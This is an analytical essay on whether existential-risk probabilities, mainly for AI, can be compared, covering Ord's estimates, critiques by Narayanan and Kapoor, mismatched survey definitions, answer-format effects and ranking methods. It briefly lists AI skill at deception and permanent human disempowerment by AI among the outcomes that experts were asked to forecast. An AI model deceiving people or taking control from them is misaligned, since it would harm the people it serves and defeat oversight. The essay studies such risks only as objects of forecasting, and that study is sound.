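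value of the next dollar = probability × loss × share of the risk removed per dollar

Ord's table gives only the probability of each catastrophe. Suppose a foundation accepts Ord's figures and has $10 million to spend on reducing the risk from either AI or engineered pandemics. Suppose also that the money would remove one ten-thousandth of the AI risk or one-thousandth of the pandemic risk (both shares are invented), and that either catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive.

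| | AI | Engineered pandemics |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe | 10% | 3.3% |
| Share of the risk that $10 million removes | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Fall in the probability, in percentage points | 0.001 | 0.0033 |
| Expected lives saved | 80,000 | about 267,000 |

The foundation should spend the money on pandemics, even though AI is three times as likely to cause a catastrophe. To justify spending on the less likely of two hazards, the money has to be more effective there by at least the ratio of their probabilities. On Ord's figures, a dollar has to remove at least three times as large a share of pandemic risk as it would of AI risk. For nuclear war the share has to be 100 times as large, and for asteroids 100,000 times. With Fodor's figure for AI and Ord's for nuclear war, AI is the less likely hazard, so AI work has to be twice as effective.

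A 100-fold difference in effectiveness is not absurd, because the share of risk removed can vary greatly even within a single hazard. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that astronomers think they have found all the near-Earth asteroids more than 10 kilometres across, and about 95% of those between 1 and 10 kilometres. None of the largest is on course to hit the Earth in the next century, so the search has cut the estimated risk from them to at most a hundredth of what it is in an average century.

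The case for funding asteroid deflection is different because, as Ord was surprised to learn, none of the proposed methods works on an asteroid big enough to threaten humanity's survival. An asteroid ten times as wide has a thousand times the mass and is a thousand times harder to push off course. The search for asteroids has gone so well that Ord suspects astronomers should now pay more attention to comets.

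The share also depends on how much money a field already has, because donors tend to fund the best projects first. In his 2024 talk, Ord said that the MacArthur Foundation had stopped funding work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, after providing about 45% of the money for it. A common assumption is that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to what a field already spends. If so, this loss would make the next dollar for that work about 1.8 times as valuable, even if the risk of nuclear war stayed the same.

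So a ranking by probability is only one input to a funding decision, and it may not be the weakest. Estimates of how much a research grant would reduce AI risk are at least as speculative as estimates of the risk itself. A foundation that doesn't know whether its money removes a thousandth or a hundred-thousandth of the risk won't gain much by refining its probability estimate from 10% to 8%.

### When a factor of ten doesn't matter

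Ord argues that even quite large disagreements about AI may not matter much in practice. He puts the existential risk from AI at 1 in 10 and imagines a sceptic who puts it at 1 in 100. Those are odds of 1 to 9 and 1 to 99, so the sceptic would reach Ord's estimate after seeing evidence that is eleven times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Two independent pieces of evidence, each a little over three times as likely, would have the same effect. Ord also thinks that an existential risk of either size should be a key global priority.

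That is reasonable for deciding whether to take AI risk seriously at all, but less reassuring for ranking hazards. At 1 in 100, AI falls below engineered pandemics in Ord's own table, and spending on AI risk would be the better choice only if it removed more than three times as large a share of that risk as the same spending would remove of the pandemic risk.

### Immense stakes

Narayanan and Kapoor think the formula becomes dangerous when the loss is extremely large. Some people count extinction as an almost unlimited loss, because it would prevent all the lives that might otherwise follow. The product is then enormous at almost any probability, so extinction risk is always everyone's top priority. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that it is rational to believe in God, however unlikely God's existence, because disbelief might lead to an eternity in hell.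 They say that policymakers don't put much trust in such reasoning, but that it leads some people in AI safety to treat AI as society's top priority.

A proponent of numerical probabilities can reply that immense stakes don't help anyone choose between extinction risks. If AI and pandemics would cause the same loss, the loss cancels out of the comparison. The choice then depends on the probability of each and the share of it that a dollar removes, so someone who thinks extinction is unimaginably bad still needs the probabilities. This reasoning fails if the loss is infinite, because a one-in-ten risk and a one-in-a-million risk then both have an infinite expected loss. But a funder can avoid the problem by asking only which project reduces the chance of extinction more.

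The reply doesn't work for other comparisons, and there Narayanan and Kapoor's charge is fair. A government also has to weigh extinction risks against hospitals and the cost of restricting AI, where the size of the loss doesn't cancel out. Suppose extinction would prevent ten million billion future lives (another invented figure). A project that lowered the risk by one in a billion would then be worth ten million lives and rank above almost any health programme, even though nobody could tell whether it had done anything.

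Much of the case for taking AI seriously doesn't need numbers like these. In the 2020 interview, Ord criticised multiplying minuscule probabilities by astronomical numbers of lives, and thought people could make a compelling case without doing so. In the 2026 interview with Wiblin, he counted only people alive today, so a 1% chance of extinction means about 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War. By the same arithmetic, the 1-in-a-million risk from asteroids means 8,000 expected deaths over a century, or 80 a year, fewer than many ordinary public health problems cause. A hazard that could kill everyone is therefore not automatically a top priority if its probability is low enough and future lives aren't counted.

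Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the size of the probability matters when billions of lives are at stake. They write that even a 1% risk would imply drastic measures, such as far higher spending or a halt to AI development, so it would be very unwise to act on a figure without a sound method behind it. If the risk were 0.01%, expected deaths would be 800,000 instead of 80 million, and the case for halting AI development would be much weaker.

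They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of possible estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. One reader of their essay asked whether the policies shouldn't also do good if the risk is high. To answer that, a government needs at least a rough idea of how high the risk could be.

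## The objection: the figures being pooled and compared measure different things

A government that wants a rough idea of the risk from AI can find plenty of figures, but few of them concern the same event. Suppose one expert puts the chance of "human extinction or disempowerment from AI, ever" at 20%, and another puts the chance of "human extinction from AI by 2100" at 2%. They may agree completely. Both may believe there is a 2% chance of extinction by 2100, a 6% chance of extinction later, and a 12% chance that people survive but permanently lose control of their future, which adds up to 20%. The average of their two answers, 11%, would then be too high for extinction by 2100 and too low for the broader outcome.

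Asking more people doesn't help. If five hundred experts answer each question the same way, the average is still 11%, with a smaller margin of error. Mismatched questions can also hide disagreement. A third expert who puts extinction by 2100 at 20% thinks that event is ten times as likely as the other two do, but gives the same figure as the one who answered the broader question.

Figures also quickly lose their definitions when they reach the public. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a post that drew over 110 million views, and many people heard of P(doom) for the first time. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) opens with researchers who "calculate the risk of human extinction", and in the next sentence gives odds of 10%, 20% or more for "the possibility of AI catastrophe". A reader can't tell whether the odds are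 for extinction or catastrophe, or what period they cover.

### Measurement, models and judgment

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic with three kinds of estimate. An inductive estimate extrapolates from past cases, a deductive one follows from a model of how something works, and a subjective one rests on the forecaster's own judgment.

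Insurers estimate a driver's chance of an accident inductively, from the accident rate among similar drivers. Those drivers are the reference class, the set of past cases used to judge a new one. Narayanan and Kapoor suppose that choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. The choice is harder for political events. When Greece seemed about to leave the euro in 2015, no country had ever done so, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock writes that a forecaster could still treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps anyone judge whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control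 of it.

Deducing a probability requires a reliable model. In *The Adventure of the Six Napoleons*, Sherlock Holmes can put the chance of catching his suspect at two-thirds because he has deduced that the man is searching six busts for a hidden jewel. The closest real-life case is asteroid risk. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones that nobody has seen. Researchers can also use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor say this works only because the system is purely physical. For AI, people have estimated how much computing power a general intelligence would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a human brain. Even if that assumption is right, the estimate doesn't address who stays in control.

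That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the reasons that forecasters gave in Karger's tournament and found speculation instead of quantitative models. One suggestion was that AI might accidentally wipe people out by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. On this view, the 1 in 10 for AI and the 1 in a million for asteroids in Ord's table are different kinds of number, so dividing one by the other does not show how much riskier AI is.

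Estimates of the existential risk from asteroids also depend partly on judgment, though. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, points out that astronomers can estimate how often a huge asteroid hits the Earth, but nobody can measure the chance that people would deflect it. An estimate of existential risk also needs the chance that people would survive the impact, which is partly a matter of judgment.

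Terrorism is another hazard with good data. Researchers have recorded the deaths in over 13,000 attacks across 50 years, and the frequency of attacks falls with their size in a pattern called a power law. titotal extended the pattern to an attack that kills everyone and got a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction within 50 years, but advises against taking that figure very seriously. The data cover about three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in deaths, and the extension covers seven more. The exponent that sets how steeply the frequency falls also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period, and across those seven orders of magnitude that difference changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion.

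AI is therefore less of a special case than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, but that is a problem for comparing hazards, because it means more of the rows in the table are based on guesses.

### Different methods for different hazards

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. About 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or a theoretical argument. For volcanoes and asteroids, researchers had extrapolated from historical and geological records, and for climate change and pandemics some had adapted large scientific models. Anyone who compares hazards using figures from this literature is therefore also comparing methods.

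Even a shared method doesn't guarantee comparable figures. Two teams estimated the chance that research on modified influenza viruses would start a global pandemic, and both multiplied the probability of a laboratory infection by the probability of a further biosecurity failure. Their answers differed by more than seven orders of magnitude, a wider gap than that between 1 in 100 and 1 in a billion. Results also vary widely between versions of the "doomsday argument", an inference from our position in human history to how long humanity is likely to last. One version gives less than a 2.5% chance that humanity dies out within 5,100 years, and another gives 20% within a century.

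Beard and colleagues scored ten methods on rigour, handling of uncertainty, ease of use for small research groups, and usefulness, and none did well on all four. They also complain that people who study existential risk often repeat badly made estimates when better ones exist. For example, one widely cited figure for supervolcanic eruptions is higher than most others, and many volcanologists think it pessimistic.

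Some authors never intended their figures for comparing hazards. The economist Nicholas Stern needed a probability of human extinction to decide how heavily to discount costs and benefits in the distant future. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, warn that people can easily misapply such a figure when deciding which risks to reduce. Ord's table avoids part of this problem because he made every estimate in it for the same purpose, whereas a collection like MichaelA's database combines estimates that different people made for different purposes.

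### How bad a catastrophe has to be

Beard and colleagues' 67 claims also differed in severity. Some authors had estimated the chance of extinction, some the chance of a lesser catastrophe, and some hadn't said how bad the event would be. Baum published a reply that sets out why this matters. For any hazard,

chance of existential catastrophe = chance of the initial event × chance that it is severe enough

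Suppose two researchers both think there is a 10% chance of a large nuclear war, and that such a war would have a 20% chance of ending civilisation and a 1% chance of killing everyone (the figures are invented). If one counts the collapse of civilisation as a catastrophe and the other counts only extinction, they will report 2% and 0.1%. Their estimates differ by a factor of twenty only because they disagree about what counts as a catastrophe. Estimating the chance of war also takes different evidence from estimating its effects. Historians and military analysts can study how wars start, but whether survivors could rebuild depends on farming, trade and government.

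Beard and colleagues largely agree with Baum in their reply, *Existential Risk Assessment*, but add that a term like "existential catastrophe" can express a value judgment as well as a description, which makes it harder to set a threshold for what counts as one. People can count deaths, but whether a stable worldwide dictatorship has destroyed humanity's potential depends partly on what they think that potential is worth. Baum had also argued that the easier methods give worse results. Beard and colleagues accept this trade-off, but think researchers could easily improve on both counts. Their original review suggests a few hours of training in how to judge one's own uncertainty, which few people who estimate these risks report having had.

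A recent study shows how much the threshold can affect an estimate. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's ratings and reasons between rounds. For "dangerous capabilities", such as skill at deception, cyberattacks or weapons design, the experts gave an average 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030.

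"Catastrophic" here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or equally grave damage to something less tangible, such as democracy. Hurricane Katrina met the financial threshold in 2005, when it did more than $100 billion of damage. The review *Extinction of the human species* cites a much higher threshold, proposed by Bostrom and Ćirković, of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses.

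| Who set the threshold | Term | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | Global catastrophe | 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage |
| Karger's tournament | Global catastrophe | Over 10% of people dying within five years, or about 800 million |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe | The destruction of humanity's long-term potential |

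The definitions also differ in how much financial loss they equate with one death. The Delphi scale uses $100,000, while Bostrom and Ćirković's definition uses $1 million. Saeri and colleagues accept that their thresholds may not match each other, and that experts may have pictured different kinds of harm. An expert who gave 21.5% could have been thinking mainly of financial damage.

They compare their results with figures from forecasting tournaments, which range from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Their own figure is about 60 to 2,000 times higher. They attribute the difference to the tournaments' stricter definition and call the comparison difficult. The definition surely explains some of the gap, but the people, dates and scenarios also differed, so nobody can say how much real disagreement would remain if everyone had answered the same question.

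The experts' categories also overlap. The experts gave 21.0% to "weapons and cyberattacks", but an AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could fall under that category or under dangerous capabilities. Anyone who adds the two figures will count some disasters twice.

The figures also cover different time spans, five years for the Delphi figure and a century for Ord's estimates. If the chance of catastrophic harm stayed at 21.5% in every five-year period, the chance of at least one such event in a century would be about 99%. The risk is unlikely to stay constant for that long, but the calculation shows why comparing 21.5% with Ord's 10% doesn't establish that one risk is about twice the other.

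Surveys about outcomes closer to extinction have a milder version of the same problem. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace says it isn't clear what respondents to her survey had in mind when asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Some wrote in other risks, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about problems other than extinction. She doesn't think the distinction between extinction and disempowerment matters for every purpose, since both would be extremely bad. But "extinction" may bring different causes to mind, so readers who shorten the result to "5% risk of extinction" could mislead themselves.

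### What people do about the risk

The estimates also assume different responses from society. Ord's figures allow for the chance that people will take the risks more seriously and act on them. Saeri and colleagues' main scenario assumes that governments and companies continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. When they asked the same experts to assume "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures, the figure for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%.

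The assumption can also affect comparisons between risks. "Competitive dynamics", a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems, started at 16.6%, close to the 18% for "power centralization". With the new measures, the figures fell to 7% and 11%, so the two risks no longer looked nearly equal. Saeri and colleagues described the measures only briefly to avoid anchoring experts on a particular amount of spending, and they accept that the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

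Asking people to assume that nobody slows AI down can produce a much higher figure. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. Afterwards, the median estimate among 89 participants was a 70% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment. They had chosen to attend and had just heard the case for alarm. But they were also estimating the result of "unimpeded AI development", and Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers doesn't include that condition. Someone who thinks development has a 10% chance of going unimpeded, and sees no danger otherwise, could consistently answer 70% in Kestin and Soares's survey and 7% in Grace and colleagues'.

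One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay doubted that AI has a natural baseline for such estimates. A forecaster can ask what an asteroid would do if people did nothing, or what would happen to the climate if most emitters carried on much as before, as they would without new incentives. But AI companies try to make their systems controllable anyway, because customers want products that do what they ask, so a forecaster can't easily imagine AI improving while safety stands still. The reader thought this made probabilities of AI catastrophe useless. That seems too strong, because a survey team can still describe one particular future and ask about it.

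### Percentages and "1 in X"

Even the format of the answer can affect people's estimates. titotal quotes an experiment from Karger and colleagues' 2023 report on their tournament. They surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, they gave people from the same sample examples of improbable events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the risk of extinction as a "1-in-X" chance, with X left blank. The median fell by a factor of 750,000 for any cause, to 1 in 15 million, and by a factor of 600,000 for AI, to 1 in 30 million.

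Karger and colleagues changed both the format and the examples, so the result doesn't show how much of the fall each caused. titotal blames anchoring, the tendency of people who are unsure to give estimates close to a number they already have in mind. People know "1 in a million" from lotteries, and mostly use percentages for events with at least a 1% chance, so either format could pull their answers towards the numbers they associate with it. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the tournament report suggested swapping the examples, so that some people would see improbable events as percentages and others would see dice rolls and coin tosses as odds.

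Grace gives several reasons in the AI Impacts FAQ for doubting that this undermines surveys of experts:

- A person who believes the risk is 0.0001%, and feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0% or 1%. It's hard to see how they would get to 5%.
- Many researchers in her survey gave 10% or more. If 5% secretly meant almost nothing, what would 10% or 50% mean?
- As far as she knows, researchers have seen the effect only once. Even if it turns out to be common, the "1-in-X" answers needn't be the more reliable ones.
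- People who think about AI risk for long enough come across other improbable events along the way, so their estimates ought to fall. But researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave similar or slightly higher figures than those who hadn't.

The experiment weakens the first reason, because the graduates' median for all causes was 5%, not 0% or 1%, and it still fell to 1 in 15 million. Perhaps many of them had no definite estimate and made one up to suit the question. Grace's last reason is better, since people who had already thought about the subject are less likely to make up an estimate. However, the people who think about it most may be those who were already worried.

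An employee of the institute, giving a personal view in the same comments, thought the format had probably affected the tournament's participants less than the public, because most of the experts already had considered opinions and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A reader replied that even a smaller effect could matter, since a shift of only three orders of magnitude in superforecasters' estimates would completely change the conclusion. Any survey team could easily test the effect by giving half its experts one format and half the other.

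### Fixing the question in advance

Proponents of numbers can answer that words have the same problems, which are harder to notice. An expert who calls the risk "serious" may also be thinking of any event, period or response by society, and a reader has little reason to ask which. When one study reports 21.5% and another 0.35%, the gap is large enough that somebody will check the definitions.

Even specialists can lose track of what a figure represents. Saeri and colleagues write that forecasters in Karger's tournament gave roughly a 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century, but that was the median among AI specialists. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor write that people tend to trust a risk estimate more when it comes as a number, because numbers usually come from a sound method. If they're right, a mismatched number can do more harm than a vague word.

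A better answer is to settle the definitions before asking anyone. Beard and colleagues describe an unpublished project in which David Manheim asked infectious disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people. Many rejected the idea outright. Manheim pointed out that other natural events could kill that many, challenged them to explain why a disease couldn't, and got them to consider what such a disease would have to be like. He then got useful answers and a reasonable amount of agreement. One expert still thought such a disease impossible, but now gave a reason, which was that public health measures would always stop it in time.

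A survey team can specify the event, the period and most of the assumptions in this way, but it can't provide the same evidence for every hazard. The way it prepares the experts may also change their answers. Manheim's questioning presumably made his specialists take the disease more seriously, and the lightning example presumably made the graduates take extinction less seriously. A team comparing hazards should at least prepare everyone in the same way.

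### Deciding with a rough probability

Hickman, who has worked at the Forecasting Research Institute and the forecasting site Metaculus, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that people have to make decisions about many risks that lack a clear reference class. One expert on nuclear weapons has compared forecasting their use to forecasting a modern American presidential election using only results from before 1804, but he still thinks people should try. Hickman also argues that a well-supported estimate of a very unlikely event is less useful for decisions than a rich body of speculation about a bigger risk.

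Ord's figures show that a comparison is reliable only when the gap between the figures is large compared with their likely errors. Suppose his estimate for AI is a hundred times too high, so the true figure is 0.1%. AI would still be a thousand times riskier than asteroids, even though one estimate has much better evidence behind it, but it would now be level with nuclear war. If the estimate were too high by a factor of 600,000, like the gap between the graduates' two answers about AI, AI would fall below asteroids.

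Hickman thinks probabilities are also useful because people can change them as evidence arrives. In December 2021, Metaculus asked its users whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Their combined forecast rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while commentators were still confidently writing that there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. Narayanan and Kapoor had objected that repeating Karger's tournament might give different numbers, but Hickman thinks forecasts should change. The Ukraine example shows that a forecast without an obvious reference class can be useful, although the forecasters could watch troop movements and found out within weeks whether they were right.

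Another of Hickman's examples contains an error that supports the case for numbers. In it, a sceptic puts the risk from AI at one in a million, but would raise this to one in a thousand if AI enabled a cyberattack that shut down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance. But a 1% chance of raising the risk to one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000 to the overall risk, ten times the sceptic's estimate. The three figures are inconsistent, which nobody could have noticed if the sceptic had used words.

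### Equal probabilities, unequal evidence

None of these replies addresses the difference in evidence between hazards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite work by Friedman and Zeckhauser on why two forecasts with the same probability can call for different policies. The forecasts can differ in confidence, meaning how well supported each probability is.

Suppose someone has tossed one coin 1,000 times and got 500 heads. They also have a visibly bent coin that they have never tossed. If they don't know which side the bend makes more likely, they should give both coins a 50% chance of heads on the next toss. If each coin then lands heads ten times in a row, their estimate for the well-tested coin should rise only to 50.5%, while their estimate for the bent coin should rise to about 92% if they began by treating every possible bias as equally likely.

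The difference in evidence doesn't matter for a single bet on the next toss, but it does if the bettor can wait or pay for more tosses first. A foundation with a 3% estimate for each of two hazards can likewise wait or pay for research before acting. If one estimate rests on decades of records and the other on a panel's impressions, research is likely to change only the second by much, so the foundation may do best to investigate that hazard before spending heavily on it.

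Narayanan and Kapoor think AI forecasts warrant little confidence because they lack a sound basis in evidence and reasonable people's estimates vary widely. They don't object to companies or private donors using the forecasts. But they argue that a government which restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that "the experts' median was 5%" is a weak one if the experts can't explain it. This is a strong argument against basing a burdensome law on one number. However, another reader of their essay pointed out that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI would probably increase existential risk, and that claim needs evidence too.

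Low confidence in an estimate isn't always a reason to do less about a risk. Rowe and Beard discuss a study that gave, with 90% confidence, a range of 0.001% to 7% for the yearly chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia. They worry that officials will take such a wide range as a sign of ignorance and ignore the risk, when the 7% is a reason to give it more attention. Officials and journalists also tend to reduce ranges to single figures. The midpoint of this range is 3.5%, but the geometric mean of its two ends (the square root of their product) is about 0.08%. Officials who saw only one of these figures would get a very different impression from those who saw only the other, and neither group would know how uncertain the estimate was.

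Beard and colleagues recommend the practice of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reports probability and confidence separately. It expresses probability in words such as "likely", which are tied to numerical ranges, and uses a second set of terms for how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. In a table of catastrophic risks, asteroids might then have a tiny probability with high confidence, and AI a much larger one with low confidence. Readers would at least see that the two figures are not equally well supported. But they would still have no formula for deciding how much a 10% with "low confidence" should count against a 0.1% with "medium confidence".

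## The middle position: ranking hazards without probabilities

A foundation that can't decide how much a doubtful 10% should count against a better-supported 0.1% could stop asking for percentages and ask its experts which hazard worries them more. People can often rank things without knowing the amounts, just as someone who lifts two suitcases can usually tell which is heavier. On this view, comparing hazards takes only a ranking, or a set of ordered categories such as "low", "moderate" and "high", so the claim that nobody can pool or compare verbal judgments is too strong. It is true of "serious", "real" and "remote", because three experts picked those words separately and nobody knows how they rank, but not of words that everyone has put in the same order beforehand.

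### Pooling categories and rankings

Suppose the foundation asks five experts to place AI in one of five categories: "negligible", "low", "moderate", "high" or "extreme". One answers "low", one "moderate", two "high" and one "extreme". The median is "high", and finding it takes no arithmetic. With an even number of experts, the two middle answers can differ, and the foundation then has to report something like "moderate to high".

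A mean is harder to justify. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, explains that answers on a scale like this can be ranked but not meaningfully added or multiplied. People often number the categories 1 to 5 and average them anyway. Suppose three experts rate one hazard 3, 3 and 3, and another 1, 2 and 5. The first has the higher mean, 3 against 2.7. But numbering "extreme" 10 instead of 5 would be equally valid, and would give the second hazard the higher mean, 4.3 against 3. The medians are 3 and 2 under either numbering.

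Saeri and colleagues had experts rate 24 AI risks on a five-point severity scale, and "dangerous capabilities" and "competitive dynamics" tied with a mean of 3.49. Yet the same experts gave the first a 21.5% chance of reaching the top category and the second 16.6%. The margins of error overlap, so part of that gap may be noise. A mean counts the step from "substantial" to "severe" as one point, although "substantial" physical harm means 1 to 99 casualties and "severe" harm extends to a million deaths.

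Experts can also rank the hazards directly. In a Borda count, a hazard gets one point for every hazard that an expert places below it. Suppose three of five experts think AI is a bigger risk than pandemics and two think the opposite. AI wins by three points to two. Now suppose the foundation adds asteroids to the list. The three experts put AI first, pandemics second and asteroids last, while the other two put pandemics first, asteroids second and AI last. Pandemics now win by seven points to six, although nobody has changed their mind about AI and pandemics.

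The foundation can avoid this by taking the hazards two at a time and following the majority on each pair. But it may then end up with no order at all:

| Expert | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | AI | Nuclear war | Pandemics |
| B | Nuclear war | Pandemics | AI |
| C | Pandemics | AI | Nuclear war |

Experts A and C put AI above nuclear war, A and B put nuclear war above pandemics, and B and C put pandemics above AI. Whichever hazard the foundation treats as worst, two of its three experts think another is worse. A Borda count doesn't help, since each hazard gets three points.

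Such cycles seem to be rare in practice. Even if three experts ranked three hazards at random, the chance of a cycle would be only 1 in 18. But the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a more general limit that applies to any rule for combining rankings of three or more options. If the rule always produces a consistent order, respects unanimous views and gives no single person control, then adding or moving a third option will sometimes reverse the order of the other two.

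Probabilities can break the deadlock. Suppose expert A's figures for AI, nuclear war and pandemics are 20%, 2% and 1%, B's are 1%, 3% and 2%, and C's are 3%, 1% and 4%. These fit the rankings in the table, and AI now has the highest mean (8%) and the highest median (3%). Someone who distrusts A's 20% will also distrust that mean, but the median would still be 3% if A had said 5%.

Ranking hazards by their median category can't produce a cycle either, because each hazard gets one place on a single scale. But some hazards will tie if there are ten of them and only five steps on the scale.

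### Words with number ranges

Some organisations fix the order of their words for likelihood by assigning each a range of probabilities. On NATO's scale for intelligence reports, "unlikely" means 10–40%, "even chance" 40–60% and "likely" 60–90%, with one more term at each end. American intelligence agencies use seven terms, including "very unlikely" for 5–20%.

Readers don't follow these scales very closely. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from American intelligence reports and asked for their lowest, highest and best estimates of what the writers meant. They then measured how far each reader's range overlapped with the official one. For example, if a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 points out of a combined span of 19, an overlap of 53%.

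| What readers saw | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Words with a link to the scale | 39% | 64% |
| Words with the range on hovering | 40% | 65% |
| Words with the range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the people with the link clicked it, and those who did looked up about two of the eight sentences. Only the brackets made much difference, and they worked by showing readers the numbers, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to avoid numbers. Wintle and colleagues also describe a Canadian intelligence unit where, from 2004 to 2011, analysts put scores out of ten beside their words. The analysts resisted at first, partly because they feared the scores would look like scientific measurements, but they got used to them.

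A survey team can instead find out what people already mean by a word by drawing its membership function, a curve that shows how well each probability fits the word, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Suppose someone says "unlikely" means 10% to 40%, with 25% as the best estimate. The curve rises in a straight line from 0 at 10% to 1 at 25%, then falls back to 0 at 40%, so 17.5% fits half as well as 25%. Wintle and colleagues averaged the curves of 809 people and set the border between neighbouring words where their curves crossed.

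A team could use the curves to pool experts' words, but the curves show how the public reads a word, and a particular expert may have meant something else by it.

Official scales also do little to distinguish between small probabilities, which words convey badly. On NATO's scale, every individual hazard in Ord's table except AI falls into the lowest category, below 10%, and AI is on the border. A scale with each category ten times higher than the last would spread them out. But an expert who ticks "between 1% and 10%" has stated a rough probability, so the disagreement with proponents of numbers is mostly about precision.

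### The World Economic Forum's ranking

One of the best-known rankings of global risks avoids probabilities altogether. For the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), about 1,300 people in business, academia, government, international organisations and civil society answered a survey in August and September 2025. Business was the largest group, at 38%. According to the World Economic Forum's account of its methods, 1,105 of them rated the severity of at least one of 33 risks from 1 to 7, over two years and over ten. The Forum ordered the risks by their average score. These are some of the results:

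| Risk | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Geoeconomic confrontation | 1 | 19 |
| Extreme weather events | 4 | 1 |
| Online harms | 12 | 18 |
| Infectious diseases | 27 | 22 |
| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | 28 | 20 |
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 30 | 5 |

In the Forum's ten-year ranking, AI is above weapons of mass destruction and infectious diseases, much as it is in Ord's table. But the Forum's survey covers anything that would harm a significant share of the world's economy, population or natural resources, not just extinction, so a respondent may have been thinking of unemployment when rating AI.

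It's also unclear what the scores measure. The Forum asked for the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk and had no separate scale for likelihood. If respondents had rated only how bad each event would be if it happened, they probably wouldn't have put nuclear and biological weapons below online harms over both periods. Many presumably gave lower scores to events they didn't expect. Others may have followed the wording strictly, and nobody can tell the two groups apart afterwards. Even if everyone had followed it strictly, the ranking would have been flawed, because a terrible but almost impossible event could have come first.

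AI ranked much higher on a different question in the same survey, which asked respondents to choose the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. It came eighth, chosen by 4% of respondents, or about 50 people. That question was about likelihood, and it also counted only first choices. A risk can therefore rank high if a few people fear it most, even if everyone else ignores it.

The World Economic Forum suggests that AI ranked 30th among risks for the next two years because respondents thought its dangers were still some way off, or counted them under other risks such as misinformation and armed conflict. Overlapping categories can therefore also distort a ranking.

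### Comparing hazards without ranking them

*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) assesses six hazards without ranking them: AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. (This is Anu Narayanan of the research organisation RAND, not the Narayanan who writes with Kapoor.) The US Congress had ordered an assessment of these hazards. For each, the RAND team asked how a catastrophe might unfold, how it would affect people, ecosystems and societies, what anyone could do about it, and how good the evidence was.

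They give frequencies where they can. A supereruption happens roughly every 15,000 years and an asteroid impact with global effects every 10 million, so the eruption is several hundred times more frequent. They report estimates of the probability of nuclear war this century that range from negligible to more than 80%. They give no figure for an AI catastrophe and call its likelihood deeply uncertain.

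Willis and colleagues defend this on two grounds. The evidence for many of the hazards is so thin that they would have little confidence in any probability, even one from a careful survey of experts. The hazards also arise in such different ways that comparing them mainly by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal". A description of the steps that lead to a disaster, by contrast, shows officials which steps researchers understand and where someone could intervene.

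That helps an official decide what kind of response each hazard needs, but it is less useful for deciding which hazards should get more money. The team's main chart plots hazards by the geographic reach of their consequences and the quality of the evidence, neither of which measures likelihood.

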